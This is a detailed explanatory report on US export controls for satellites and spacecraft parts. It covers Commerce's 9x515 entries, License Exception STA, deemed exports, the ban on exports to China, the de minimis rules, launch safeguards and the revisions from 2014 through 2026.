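Most of 9A515, and everything in 9B515, 9D515 and 9E515, is subject to column 1 for both national security and regional stability. These columns cover every country except Canada. Some microcircuits in 9A515.d are also controlled for missile technology reasons, because they could protect a missile's electronics from a nuclear explosion.

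BIS put the .e microcircuits under a lighter control, regional stability column 2, after a commenter asked for lower controls on all of 9A515. BIS reasoned that these less hardened chips did not raise the same security concerns. In 2014 this column applied to India and China but not to Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand or the NATO countries. The lighter control did not cover the know-how for making the chips. An American company could sell the 200,000-rad chip to a Japanese customer without a license, but needed a license to send that customer the design.

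Parts in .y are subject only to anti-terrorism controls, although exporters still need a license to send them to China.

Even when an item needs no license, the exporter must print the ECCN on the invoice. It must also report to the government all shipments of items in paragraphs .a to .x, including those to Canada, whatever their value.

### License Exception STA

For most items going to Country Group A:5, the exporter can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) instead of applying for a license. The rule that created STA describes its destinations as posing a relatively low risk of unauthorized use. STA's paperwork is meant to stop goods from moving on to other countries.

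STA also has a second group of destinations, Country Group A:6, which can receive certain other goods under STA but no 9x515 items. In the guidebook's 2017 list, the group consisted of Albania, Hong Kong, India, Israel, Malta, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan. Under the 2014 rules, an exporter could not use STA to ship a satellite part to India, even though India is "eligible for STA" for other goods.

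Even for A:5 countries, STA does not cover:

- spacecraft that refuel, assemble or service other spacecraft, unless BIS has ruled them eligible
- the source code in 9D515.b and the software for .d and .e microcircuits
- the technology in 9E515.b, .d and .e
- 9x515 items under missile technology controls

Commenters asked BIS to open STA to all 9x515 software and technology. BIS refused on national security grounds. It argued elsewhere in the rule that technology can matter more than the product, because a country that learns how to make something no longer has to buy it.

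To use STA, the exporter first tells the buyer the item's ECCN and obtains a signed statement. According to eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, as in force in August 2026, the buyer promises not to send the item to any prohibited destination, user or use. It also agrees to obtain the same kind of statement from its own customer if it passes the item on under STA, and to give its records to the US government on request. A buyer of 9x515 items must also let US officials check how it uses them. Government buyers in A:5 and A:6 countries do not have to sign.

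With each shipment, the exporter notifies the buyer in writing that the goods are being shipped under STA and keeps a log linking the shipment to the signed statement. BIS requires no particular form for the statement, but its *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) FAQs* include a template for 9x515 items.

License Exception STA restricts satellite parts less than the military goods in the 600 series. Those goods must generally end up with the US government or an allied government, even if they pass through several companies first. That limit doesn't apply to satellite parts, so a French company that receives the bracket under STA can build it into a satellite for a private broadcaster.

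### Other exceptions and individual licenses

Several narrower exceptions may apply when STA does not. One covers 9A515 shipments worth up to $1,500, so a cheap bracket could go to India without a license. Others cover temporary exports, replacement parts and shipments to US government agencies. BIS also added an exception that lets American universities send research satellites and parts to universities and government research centers outside Country Group D:5, if the sender made the hardware only for fundamental research and everyone involved will publish the results.

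If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a license. BIS decides case by case whether the sale would be contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, except that it refuses applications for China. For countries in Country Group D:5, it follows the State Department's arms embargo policies, so the decision should be the same as if the item were still on the Munitions List.

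A whole satellite can have two destinations, the country that launches it and the country that controls it in orbit. If a Japanese company buys an American satellite and launches it from French Guiana, which is part of France, the exporter can use License Exception STA because Japan and France are both in Country Group A:5. If the company chooses an Indian rocket instead, India becomes a destination along with Japan, and under the 2014 rules the exporter needs a license.

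The application for that license must include a plan for protecting American technology, approved by the Defense Department, and a plan for protecting encryption, approved by the National Security Agency. The applicant can submit drafts if talks with the agencies are under way. The applicant must also show that it has arranged for the Defense Department to monitor the launch. For launches in NATO countries and other major allies, the applicant can instead submit a Defense Department document stating that the department does not require these measures.

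The rules still apply once the satellite is in orbit. If its Japanese owner sells it to an Indian company, the transfer of control counts as a re-export from Japan to India, even though the satellite stays in orbit.

One commenter asked for a single license to cover a satellite program from the first sales talks to support in orbit. BIS replied that it could generally grant one if the applicant could specify all the items, users, uses and destinations. A company can specify these more easily once it has a buyer and a launch site than while it is still looking for customers.

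### The three items compared

The table shows the results for the three items under the 2014 rules. It assumes that the satellite's launch country raises no separate requirement and that no restriction applies to the buyer.

| Item | Canada | Japan | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications satellite (9A515.a) | No license | STA | License, decided case by case | Refused |
| 200,000-rad microcircuit (9A515.e) | No license | No license | License, unless the shipment is worth $1,500 or less | Refused |
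| Purpose-made bracket (9A515.x) | No license | STA | License, unless the shipment is worth $1,500 or less | Refused |

The bracket is a piece of shaped metal, but it receives almost the same treatment as the satellite, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The microcircuit is more sophisticated than the bracket but can go to Japan with less paperwork. This is because the agencies measured the microcircuit and decided that it needed less control, while the catch-all covers the bracket without anyone having assessed it individually.

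The largest difference today concerns India, which BIS moved from A:6 to A:5 in August 2018. An exporter can now send the satellite and the bracket to India under STA, and the microcircuit no longer needs an individual license if it meets STA's conditions. The policy of refusing licenses for China has not changed.

The entries have also changed. By 2017, missile technology controls covered some of the microcircuits in 9A515.e, so an exporter has to check which part of that paragraph applies. Exporters now also need a ruling before using STA for several types of spacecraft and the items in a newer paragraph, 9A515.g. But they can now request STA for the technology in 9E515.b, .d and .e, which the 2014 rules excluded outright. The Commerce, Defense and State departments consider whether the item gives the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage, and whether countries other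 than close allies and partners already supply it.

Commerce eased the rules again in October 2024. *Commerce and State Modernize US Space Related Export Controls* (Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues, 2024) describes three regulatory actions that reduced the burden on exporters of commercial space items. The package included a proposed license exception for commercial space activities, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's summary, *BIS, DDTC Issue New Rules for Space-Related Export Controls*. Some shipments to allies that needed License Exception STA in 2014 may now need no authorization.

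### Deemed exports

A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If it shows controlled design data to a foreign engineer in its California office, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees.

The company works out whether it needs a license to share technology with a foreign engineer much as it would for a shipment. Suppose it wants four engineers, from Canada, Japan, India and China, to help design the communications satellite. Under the 2014 rules, it could share the technology in 9E515.a with the Canadian engineer without a license and with the Japanese engineer under STA. It would need a license for the Indian engineer, and BIS would refuse one for the Chinese engineer. If the work involved the technology in 9E515.b, the company would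 need a license for the Japanese engineer too.

For STA releases inside one country, a written notice replaces the buyer's statement. The company tells the engineer that the EAR limit further disclosure, or puts equivalent limits in a nondisclosure agreement. Both sides keep a copy.

Companies can overlook this rule because no goods cross a border and no customs form prompts them to check. The rule also applies to universities and hobbyists. One commenter asked BIS to let amateurs who build radio satellites share their designs freely with people from A:5 countries. BIS refused because the risk from releasing 9E515.b technology does not depend on whether anyone makes money. It noted that ordinary classroom teaching is often outside the EAR.

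The transfer to Commerce still made it easier to employ foreign engineers. The guidebook explains that they previously needed State's authorization to work on any element of a satellite that contained munitions parts. A company can now restrict access to those parts and let foreign engineers work on the rest of the satellite, subject to Commerce's rules.

### Programs that need both agencies

A company cannot always tell from a correct classification which agency it will deal with, because one satellite program can include several kinds of export. Launch support, for example, remains a defense service. *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites* (2014), a law firm's summary, points out that it needs State's approval even if the American engineers hand over no technical data.

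A manufacturer can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to export a communications satellite for a Japanese operator, with a launch from French Guiana, without applying for a license. If its engineers help the French launch company fit the satellite to the rocket, they need an agreement approved by the State Department. For a launch from India under the 2014 rules, the manufacturer needed a Commerce license for the satellite as well as State's approval for the engineers' help.

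Spare parts can cause the same problem, because a replacement for a munitions-listed antenna needs a State Department license when it is shipped separately.

BIS told commenters that it had tried to avoid double licensing. When an exporter sends Commerce items for use in or with a defense article, State can cover both under one license. The exporter could therefore put the replacement antenna and its purpose-made bracket on a single State application. BIS cannot license munitions. The November 2014 corrections confirmed that for mixed shipments, exporters can use State's standard warning against diversion without adding Commerce's.

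These arrangements reduce the paperwork for a shipment, but the company remains subject to State's system. One commenter predicted that most companies would keep paying State's fees because at least one of their products would remain a munition. BIS accepted that some companies would have to deal with both agencies, but expected many to have only Commerce items. A small firm that makes only brackets could drop its State registration, which then cost at least $2,250 a year, but a satellite manufacturer that supports foreign launches would have to keep it.

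## Keeping satellites and parts out of China and off Chinese rockets

When the Clinton administration took commercial satellites off the munitions list in 1996, the US arms embargo on China stopped applying to them, because it covered only defense articles. But a 1990 law, which Congress passed in response to the Tiananmen Square killings, still required the president to declare each launch on a Chinese rocket to be in the national interest. Hoffner counts nine satellites that China launched under munitions controls before the 1996 transfer.

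Some advocates of the later reform expected China to be the main political obstacle. In 2010 Mike Gold, an executive at the space habitat company Bigelow Aerospace, said, "I think you have to completely take China off the table." Congress excluded China when it let the president return satellites to the Commerce list.

### The ban in the 2013 statute

The ban comes from section 1261 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013, which the U.S. Code (2012) reprints in its notes to the Arms Export Control Act. It covers China, North Korea and any state sponsor of terrorism. No one may send a transferred satellite or related item, "directly or indirectly", to the governments of these countries, to any company or person in them, or to anyone acting on their behalf.

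The act also prohibits launching these satellites from the listed countries, or on rockets that their governments or companies own, operate or manufacture. The ban therefore covers Chinese rockets launched from other countries.

Congress applied the ban to transferred items "whether or not enumerated on the Commerce Control List". Commerce therefore cannot allow a satellite part to be exported to China by moving it to a less strict entry on the list.

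The president can waive the ban case by case, but must first find that the waiver is in the national interest and give the relevant congressional committees at least 30 days' notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot waive the ban when it decides an ordinary license application.

For other countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, Congress required only a "presumption of denial", which allows approval in exceptional cases. Congress also ordered the president to monitor how foreign buyers use the transferred items. The director of national intelligence must report each year on foreign attempts to acquire them illegally.

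### How BIS put the ban into its rules

A policy of refusing licenses can block only exports that require a license. Under Commerce's ordinary rules, some satellite parts could have gone to China without one, so BIS had to close several gaps.

The Commerce Department began by writing the policy of denial into both its national security rules and its regional stability rules. The less hardened microcircuits in 9A515.e are not controlled for national security reasons, but the regional stability rules still apply to them.

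The anti-terrorism controls on the minor parts in 9A515.y do not require a license for China, so BIS added a separate license requirement for sending any 9x515 item there. By 2017 these parts included flight cable assemblies for spacecraft, which an American company could send to most countries without a license but needed a license to send to China.

BIS also blocked almost all license exceptions for 9x515 items going to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. A company cannot use the $1,500 exception to send a cheap bracket to China, or the servicing exception to return a repaired part there. The main remaining exception covers official use by the US government.

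Another gap was that a foreign company could use American drawings to make a satellite part abroad with no American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, the company needs a BIS license to send the part to a D:5 country if the drawings and the finished part both fall under 9x515. The same applies to parts from a factory built on 9x515 technology. After some exporters asked whether the rule also covered other countries, BIS confirmed in its November 2014 corrections that for 9x515 items it covers only D:5 and Country Group E:1, the group for North Korea and the state sponsors of terrorism.

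For embargoed countries outside E:1 and China, BIS follows the State Department's arms embargo policies. One commenter objected that State's regulations labeled only about half of the D:5 countries as subject to arms embargoes. The commenter counted ten United Nations embargoes and three American ones. BIS kept the whole group because it matched the list of countries in State's embargo rules. With a shorter list, moving satellites to Commerce would have loosened controls on the countries left off, which was not the purpose of the reform.

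### American parts in foreign satellites

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product going to most destinations is not subject to the EAR if controlled American content is 25 percent or less of its value. For 9x515 content going to a D:5 country, the allowed share is zero. BIS applies the same limit to military goods in the 600 series and has since used a similar limit in its chip controls.

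When BIS applies this test to a satellite, it counts both the launch country and the country that controls the satellite in orbit as destinations. If either is in Country Group D:5, the allowed share is zero.

One commenter asked whether the zero limit would apply to a satellite that only passed through a D:5 country on its way to a launch site. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that passing through a country generally does not require a license, with exceptions for certain countries.

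Suppose a French company builds a $50 million communications satellite whose only controlled American content is a $2,000 bracket in 9A515.x. The bracket accounts for 0.004 percent of the satellite's value. A 25 percent limit on controlled American content would be $12.5 million.

| Buyer | Launch site | 9x515 content allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian company | French Guiana | $12.5 million | The satellite is outside the EAR |
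| Brazilian company | China | None | The satellite needs a license, which BIS refuses |
| Chinese company | French Guiana | None | The satellite needs a license, which BIS refuses |

In the first case, neither Brazil nor France is in D:5, so the French company does not need American permission to deliver or launch the satellite. It would need a BIS license for the same sale if the satellite contained $13 million of controlled American parts. If the bracket were on the munitions list, the see-through rule would require the State Department's permission even for a single part.

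In the other two cases, the $2,000 bracket brings the whole $50 million satellite under US rules. The manufacturer must either replace the bracket with a non-US part or give up the Chinese launch or customer.

The rule can also apply after launch. If the Brazilian company later sells the satellite to a Chinese operator, the transfer of control counts as a re-export to China. The zero limit would then apply to a satellite that was outside the EAR when it left France.

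One commenter suggested that a buyer under License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) could build a part into a larger product to get around its promise not to send the part to a prohibited destination. BIS answered that a foreign product with any 9x515 content always needs a license to go to a D:5 country.

Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who led the department's part of the reform, said in 2016 that no American content could go to China, "regardless of significance", which goes slightly further than the regulations. An ordinary American screw is not a 9x515 item, because the definition of "specially designed" exempts fasteners. A European satellite with American screws and no 9x515 parts can therefore go to China if its other American content stays within the normal limits.

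The zero limit's main effect is to make foreign manufacturers choose between American parts and Chinese business. Keeping a bracket out of China does little by itself, because China gains almost nothing from one. The limit gives the United States influence when a part is hard to replace, as when American technology in European imaging satellites blocked their sale to China. But a manufacturer can easily buy a bracket elsewhere, and then the American supplier loses the sale while China still gets its satellite. Hoffner argues that the ban limited the reform's commercial effect for this reason.

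The rule also depends on foreign manufacturers knowing the classification of every American part they use. Before the reform, Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, sold its Spacebus 4000 satellite as free of parts under the US munitions rules. As Hoffner recounts, a State Department investigation found that this had never been true. Several American suppliers, including the New York company Aeroflex, had failed to get export licenses for their parts, and the government later fined them. Under STA, the supplier must tell the buyer each part's classification, which makes such a mistake less likely but does not help if the supplier gets the classification wrong.

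### The objection to stricter rules for civil parts

Several commenters on the 2013 proposal objected to how BIS planned to treat China. One pointed out that BIS would refuse every application to send a 9x515 item there, but would review applications for 600 series military goods case by case. The stated policy would therefore be stricter for a television satellite bracket than for an army truck part.

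The commenter called this inconsistent, because BIS treated satellite parts more leniently than military goods in other respects, such as the conditions of STA.

A second commenter said that a policy of denial was inappropriate for commercial items with no military or intelligence use. Another asked BIS to let foreign satellites go to China if they contained no more than 25 percent controlled American content.

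BIS gave all three commenters much the same answer, that the 2013 act required the stricter treatment. It added that it would review 600 series items for China under the State Department's arms embargo policy. That policy would normally lead to a refusal for the truck part too, so the practical difference between the two groups was smaller than the first commenter suggested.

The legal argument is strong for direct exports because the act forbids sending transferred satellites and related items to China, makes no exception for harmless ones, and allows only the president to waive the ban. BIS could not have approved these exports case by case without violating the act.

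The argument is weaker for foreign satellites with a few American parts, because the act does not mention the *de minimis* rule. The word "indirectly" supports BIS's reading, since a part inside a French satellite still reaches China. But the meaning of "related items" is less clear. Congress defined the term in the 1998 act as a short list that included fuel, test equipment, payload adapters and replacement parts. A bracket built into a new satellite does not obviously fit that list, and the 2013 act gave no new definition.

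BIS seems to have anticipated this doubt, saying that even if the act had left it a choice, it would have kept the zero limit for China on national security and foreign policy grounds. It did not explain what harm a small civil part could do, so it left the commenters' objection to the policy itself largely unanswered.

BIS's own judgment also partly explains the zero limit for the rest of D:5. Congress required a presumption of denial only for countries under a comprehensive arms embargo, but BIS applied the zero limit to the whole group.

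### Launch safeguards

A satellite company can help a foreign rocket program without exporting any parts to it. The company's engineers have to work with the launch company on how to attach the satellite to the rocket and protect it from vibration. If the launch fails, they may help find out why. Congress wrote its launch safeguards in 1998 to control this exchange of knowledge, and in 2013 it kept them in force for satellites on the Commerce list.

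For launches outside NATO and other major allies, the exporter's technology control plan sets out how the company will keep its launch partner from learning more than the license allows.

Under the 1998 act, the Defense Department's monitors have to cover every aspect of the launch, including:

- technical discussions, including those about design and repair
- transport of the satellite and preparations at the launch site
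- the fitting of the satellite to the rocket, testing and the launch itself
- the return of equipment to the United States
- any investigation of a failure, delay or cancellation

The company has to notify the Defense Department before each meeting with the foreign launch provider, and certify after the launch that it did so. Intelligence officials receive copies of the license applications to check that the stated users are genuine. When either department issues a license for a foreign launch, it has to notify Congress.

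Because the 2013 act bans Chinese launches, the safeguards now mainly affect launches from other countries that are not US allies, such as India and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan, home to the Russian-run Baikonur launch site, received only ten shipments of 9x515 items between June 2014 and June 2021, but they were worth $585 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fourth Rule of USML to CCL Regulatory Change* (2021). At an average of $58.5 million each, most were probably whole satellites on their way to launch.

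Commerce controls the satellite, but American help with a foreign launch or a failure investigation is still a defense service that needs the State Department's approval. The Office of Space Commerce (2017) explains in its guidebook that the requirement covers training, planning and work at the launch site, regardless of who owns the satellite or rocket or where either comes from.

The rule covers cases that the *de minimis* rule does not. If a European company builds a satellite with no American parts and books a Chinese rocket, the satellite is outside US export controls, but an American consultant would still need the State Department's approval to help with the launch. The department would normally refuse under the arms embargo.

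It also closes the gap that the Intelsat 708 case exposed in 1996. Loral's licenses did not authorize it to take part in the investigation of the failed launch, according to the law firm Milbank's commentary *ITAR reform a work in progress*. The company later paid a $14 million fine. Today an American company would need State's approval to join such an investigation, and Defense Department officials would have to monitor its work.

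The rule applies only to Americans, so a Chinese company could still seek this kind of advice from European engineers unless their governments forbade it. The Chinese launch company's 1996 review committee also included people from the German firm Daimler-Benz Aerospace.

### Hong Kong

For the first six years after the reform, the ban on exports to China did not cover Hong Kong, which the EAR treated as a separate destination outside D:5. Companies could not use STA to send satellite parts there, but BIS could approve licenses case by case. The 25 percent limit also applied, so the French satellite with one American bracket could have gone to a Hong Kong operator without American permission.

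This was a significant opening because a satellite controlled by a Hong Kong company can also serve customers in mainland China. Between June 2014 and June 2021, Hong Kong received 49 shipments of 9x515 items worth $166.4 million. It ranked fifteenth among destinations by value, and mainland China was not in the top fifteen. BIS did not publish what the shipments contained or who received them, so the figures do not show whether any items served mainland users.

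The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended Hong Kong's separate treatment in December 2020 with *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020). President Trump had decided earlier that year that the city was no longer autonomous enough to be treated differently from the rest of China. The policy of denial and the zero limit now apply to Hong Kong as well.

The change also affects operators that already have American satellites in orbit. If a satellite develops an unfamiliar fault, the manufacturer may need to share controlled repair technology with the operator. Sharing it with a Hong Kong operator would now count as an export to China.

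A similar weakness remains for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. During the 2013 consultation, a commenter asked whether the license requirement for transferring a satellite in orbit would depend on the buyer's place of incorporation or its ownership. BIS answered that it would look at where the company resides, such as its country of incorporation or main place of business. A European company with Chinese investors would therefore normally count as a European buyer.

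The statute also bans transfers to anyone acting on behalf of a Chinese company or the Chinese government. But officials first have to discover the relationship, which may be difficult if the investors work through several companies. BIS tells exporters to treat as a warning any sign that a satellite part may go on to a D:5 country. It also acknowledged in 2014 that no one had applied its definition of an in-orbit transfer since 1999, and that the definition would need to be refined as new kinds of business appeared.

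## Revising the limits as technology and alliances change

The State and Commerce departments expected some of the 2014 limits to become outdated, so they published both rules in interim form and kept asking for comments. In the Federal Register, State invited comments until June 27, 2014 on imaging satellites, nuclear power systems for spacecraft, and its special controls on foreign launches. It also promised to review over the next six months whether the controls on civil imaging satellites needed further changes. Both departments planned to keep checking the rules against license and shipment data.

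If the agencies were late, none of these promises had any effect, because the old limit stayed in force until they agreed on a new one.

### Moving trivial parts to lighter controls

When a company asks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to move a minor part to paragraph .y of entry 9A515, the Commerce, State and Defense departments must all agree. BIS then adds a description of the part to the list. Other exporters can rely on the description without seeing the original ruling, as long as their part fits it and was specially designed for a spacecraft or another item the paragraph covers.

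The Bureau of Industry and Security added the first entry to the list in July 2015. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2017) added five more, for thermistors (temperature sensors), ceramic microwave filters, magnetic sensors, small connectors and flight cables.

The paragraph still had only six entries in October 2024, when an interim rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), added y.7 to y.74, starting with public address systems. Companies had suggested many of the parts in comments, and NASA and BIS's technical advisory committees helped choose them. The rule added more than ten times as many entries as had been added in the previous decade. Companies may have had little reason to petition for additions earlier, since the petitioner does the work and its competitors share the benefit.

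### The limit on telescope aperture

A telescope's aperture, the width of the opening that gathers light, limits how much detail a satellite can see, however good its other parts are. The smallest detail a perfect telescope can resolve on the ground is about 1.22 times the wavelength of the light, multiplied by the satellite's altitude and divided by the aperture. For green light and an altitude of 500 kilometers, a 0.35-meter aperture can resolve details of roughly one meter.

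In 2014 State set the limit for ordinary optical and infrared cameras at 0.35 meters. Companies had asked for a higher limit that matched what other countries could build and what customers were buying. State refused "at this time", but promised the six-month review because it accepted that the technology and its civil uses were changing.

The State Department received 11 comments on its interim rule. Three commenters asked it to raise the limit to as much as 1.1 meters, to reflect the market for satellite images and advances in telescopes. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2017) raised the limit to 0.50 meters, effective January 15, 2017. The new limit appeared almost 32 months after the old one.

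| Aperture | Smallest detail from 500 km | List in November 2014 | List since January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m | 0.96 m | Commerce | Commerce |
| 0.40 m | 0.84 m | Munitions | Commerce, under stricter rules |
| 0.50 m | 0.67 m | Munitions | Commerce, under stricter rules |
| 1.1 m | 0.31 m | Munitions | Munitions |

The companies based their argument on what was already on the market, while the State Department asked which telescopes still gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage. A product can be on sale and still give such an advantage if few countries can make it. But State did not explain why the advantage began at 0.50 meters and not at 0.70 or 0.90. Part of the reason may be the drafters' practice of publishing a lower figure when the real one was classified, but outsiders cannot check this.

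State made a matching change for lenses and mirrors sold separately. It raised the limit for ordinary ones to 0.50 meters but kept it at 0.35 meters for optics that can change shape to sharpen an image.

### A satellite with a 0.40-meter telescope

In 2015, an American company's civil imaging satellite with a 0.40-meter aperture would have been a munition under the State Department's control, even if it had none of the other capabilities on the munitions list.

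Since January 2017 the satellite has belonged in a new Commerce entry, 9A515.a.1, for apertures above 0.35 meters and up to 0.50 meters. But BIS controlled it more strictly than a communications satellite, requiring a license for every destination, including Canada. The company could not use License Exception STA unless BIS first ruled the satellite eligible. A working group chaired by the State Department would review the application, and the US government could insist on an agreement with the buyer's government.

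Commerce had in effect created a new level of control between the munitions list and the ordinary 9x515 rules. The company still benefited because the *de minimis* rule replaced the see-through rule for foreign products containing its hardware, except those going to embargoed countries. The change affected few sales, and BIS expected only 10 to 20 more license applications a year.

The new level also tightened export rules for some satellites that Commerce already controlled, although the agencies presented the revision as a relaxation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed in it radar satellites that operate between 1 and 10 gigahertz with a bandwidth of at least 100 but less than 300 megahertz. BIS described these as moving from the munitions list, but the State Department's 2014 text had already left them off it. From November 2014, an exporter could send such a satellite to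 Canada without a license and to Japan under the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) license exception. From January 2017, the exporter needed a license for Canada, and also for Japan unless BIS ruled the satellite eligible for STA. The same change applied to small infrared imaging satellites.

### Other corrections in 2017

Comments were more effective at correcting the wording of the rules than at moving the limits. One commenter noticed that State controlled electronics for sensor coolers only if they were "specially designed" for that purpose, but had left these words out of the next entry, on vibration suppression. That entry accidentally covered some ordinary commercial electronics, so State added the words. State also clarified that a satellite is not "tracking" fixed points when it watches them to find its own position.

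State narrowed its controls on crewed craft as well. The 2014 entry covered craft with their own main engines. Its replacement covers suborbital craft that carry listed engines and are designed to enter the atmosphere, which is closer to the National Space Society's 2013 proposal to concentrate on vehicles that could reach a target on Earth. Servicing craft that grapple or dock with other spacecraft stayed on the munitions list, unless they dock only through NASA's standard docking system. Other servicing craft moved to the new, stricter Commerce level.

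A new Munitions List entry covers spacecraft that "autonomously perform collision avoidance". It may become outdated, because any company with hundreds of satellites has an ordinary commercial reason to automate collision avoidance.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

The munitions entry's limit on aperture also covered NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, although it was never meant for such a telescope. Webb observes distant galaxies in infrared light with a mirror 6.5 meters across, 13 times the new limit. The entry made no exception for telescopes that point away from the Earth. State's 2014 rule had exempted them only from an additional label for especially significant military equipment.

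In 2017, the State Department added a note removing the James Webb Space Telescope and its instruments from the munitions list, and the Commerce Department created entries for the telescope and its specially designed parts. Any Webb part listed elsewhere on the munitions list stayed on that list when a company shipped it separately.

The note names one telescope instead of exempting astronomical telescopes in general, so the agencies have to deal with each later one separately. Two later NASA observatories, the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope and the planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, are on a list of programs that would benefit from an exception Commerce proposed in 2024.

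### The October 2024 changes

State and Commerce began the next general revision in March 2019 by asking the public what to change. Commerce received 19 comments, 12 of them from major space companies. Many commenters wanted more items moved off the munitions list, a decision only State could make. The agencies took no broad action until after the National Space Council, a White House body, discussed the subject in December 2023 and the two departments were told to review their controls. On October 23, 2024, Commerce published a final rule, an interim rule and a proposed rule, and State published a proposal. The law firm Akin titled its summary *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls*.

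The final rule, also titled *Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), removed the license requirement for exports to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom of the imaging and servicing spacecraft in the stricter Commerce level, their sensitive components and the related technology. The 0.40-meter satellite can now go to those countries without a license, but still needs one for France or Japan.

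BIS estimated that it would receive 90 fewer applications a year. It had not denied any applications to send these items to the three countries in the previous five years, which would be about 450 applications at a steady rate. The reviews may still have led to conditions on some licenses, but BIS said the change brought the rules into line with what the agencies were already doing.

BIS estimated the saving to the public at $1,672 a year, counting only the half hour or so it takes to fill in each form. It left out the time a company spends waiting for an answer, which can matter far more to a buyer comparing suppliers.

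### Lighter rules for parts

The interim rule affected far more products. It moved 9A515.x, the catch-all for spacecraft parts, to the second columns of the national security and regional stability controls, which cover fewer countries than the first columns. The change eased exports to more than 40 allies and partners, according to ExecutiveGov's *BIS Updates Export Controls for Space-Related Products*.

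In 2014, the purpose-made bracket from the earlier examples could go to Japan only with the buyer's signed statement under STA. It now needs neither a license nor a statement. The technology needed to make the bracket also moved to the lighter controls.

BIS also reversed the catch-all's default for unnamed parts. In 2014, every unnamed part was controlled more strictly until the agencies agreed to move it to .y. Since October 2024, an unnamed part is controlled less strictly until the agencies decide it needs more control and move it to a new paragraph, .w, which was empty when BIS created it.

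The new arrangement suits parts better, because most are more like a bracket than a sensor, and the munitions list already names the most sensitive ones. BIS has less information, however, because it no longer requires the written promises that buyers in these countries had to give under STA. Exporters still have to report their own shipments, and the ban on sending the parts to China still applies.

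### The unfinished proposals

State's proposal would move some items from the munitions list to Commerce's control, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS, DDTC Publish a Series of Rules* (2024). In *BIS and DDTC Announce New Rules to Modernize Space-Related Export Controls*, ArentFox Schiff called the proposed changes to State's regulations relatively modest and said they mainly improved organization and clarity.

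A third document, Commerce's proposed rule *Export Administration Regulations*, would adapt the Commerce Control List to State's changes and create License Exception Commercial Space Activities. The exception would cover exports that fall entirely within an official space agency program. Thompson Hine lists six NASA programs, including the Lunar Gateway station, the Orion crew vehicle and Mars Sample Return. The exception would also cover crewed spacecraft used for tourism and research.

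Despite its name, the exception would therefore not help a purely commercial satellite program, such as one selling imaging satellites to private customers, unless the program carried people or formed part of an agency's project.

Neither department appears to have finalized these proposals by early December 2026. Work on the interim rule for parts has gone further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the original comment period, and in spring 2025 it was finalizing the changes, according to the government's regulatory agenda. *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that the White House office that reviews regulations received a new space rule from BIS on June 15, 2026. It is another interim final rule, and its title matches that of the 2024 rule on parts, not the proposal for the new exception.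 BIS does not seem to have published it yet.

On August 20, 2026, President Trump issued *The National Space Transportation Policy* (White House, 2026), a memorandum known as NSPM-17 that replaced a 2013 policy. Its recipients included the secretaries of State and Commerce. Boucher (2026) reported in *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open* that the policy sets a target of more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, about six times the number of American orbital launches in 2025.

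State and Commerce have 120 days, until December 18, 2026, to review and update their export policies for space transportation. They must also review export controls so that American companies can sell more to allies and partners, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues National Space Transportation Policy Targeting 1000 Annual Launches*. Boucher notes that Canada's position will stay unsettled until the deadline.

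The policy deals mainly with rockets and related technology, so it may leave the aperture limit unchanged. It matters more for the dispute over launch and reentry vehicles, in which State had relied partly on the Missile Technology Control Regime. *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the United States long treated the regime's presumption of denial, which a government can overcome for good reason, as a flat policy of denial. It describes the new policy as the latest step in a move away from this reading under three successive administrations.

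### Countries that change level

The government can tighten controls on a country much faster than it has usually changed the technical limits. Country Group D:5 follows the State Department's list of embargoed countries. When the department added Russia to that list in March 2021, Russia joined China in the group, and exporters did not have to reclassify anything.

Adding Russia to D:5 still had a large effect on Russian buyers. Before then, BIS reviewed license applications for satellites and parts going to Russia case by case, and a French satellite with one American bracket could go to a Russian operator without American permission. Afterward, the same sale needed a license, and BIS had to review the application under State's embargo policy.

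Moving a country to a different group changes how BIS treats new applications, but it does not by itself cancel licenses that BIS has already issued. To stop shipments at once, the government must also revoke those licenses.

The United States still needed Russia's cooperation on the International Space Station, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made exceptions for the station while keeping its broader controls on Russia. By 2024 even the minor parts in 9A515.y needed a license for Russia, but BIS exempted those for use on the station. It also added an exception to its Russia sanctions for station hardware needed in Russia at short notice for a launch.

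BIS eased the limits on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 by adding it to Country Group A:5, the closest allies and partners. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) explains that the UAE government can now receive certain commercial satellites under License Exception STA. A private company there can do so only if BIS has approved it by name. When BIS published the rule, it had approved two companies, both in AI and cloud computing, so a private satellite operator in Abu Dhabi still needed a license for each purchase. Eligibility for STA therefore depends on the buyer as well as the country's group, which was enough by itself for most satellite exports in 2014.

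### Whether the revisions kept pace

The aperture limit did not keep pace with the market. State acknowledged in 2014 and 2017 that the technology was evolving, but it raised the limit by only 15 centimeters, to less than half of what companies had requested. The upper limit in Commerce's entry was still 0.50 meters in October 2024.

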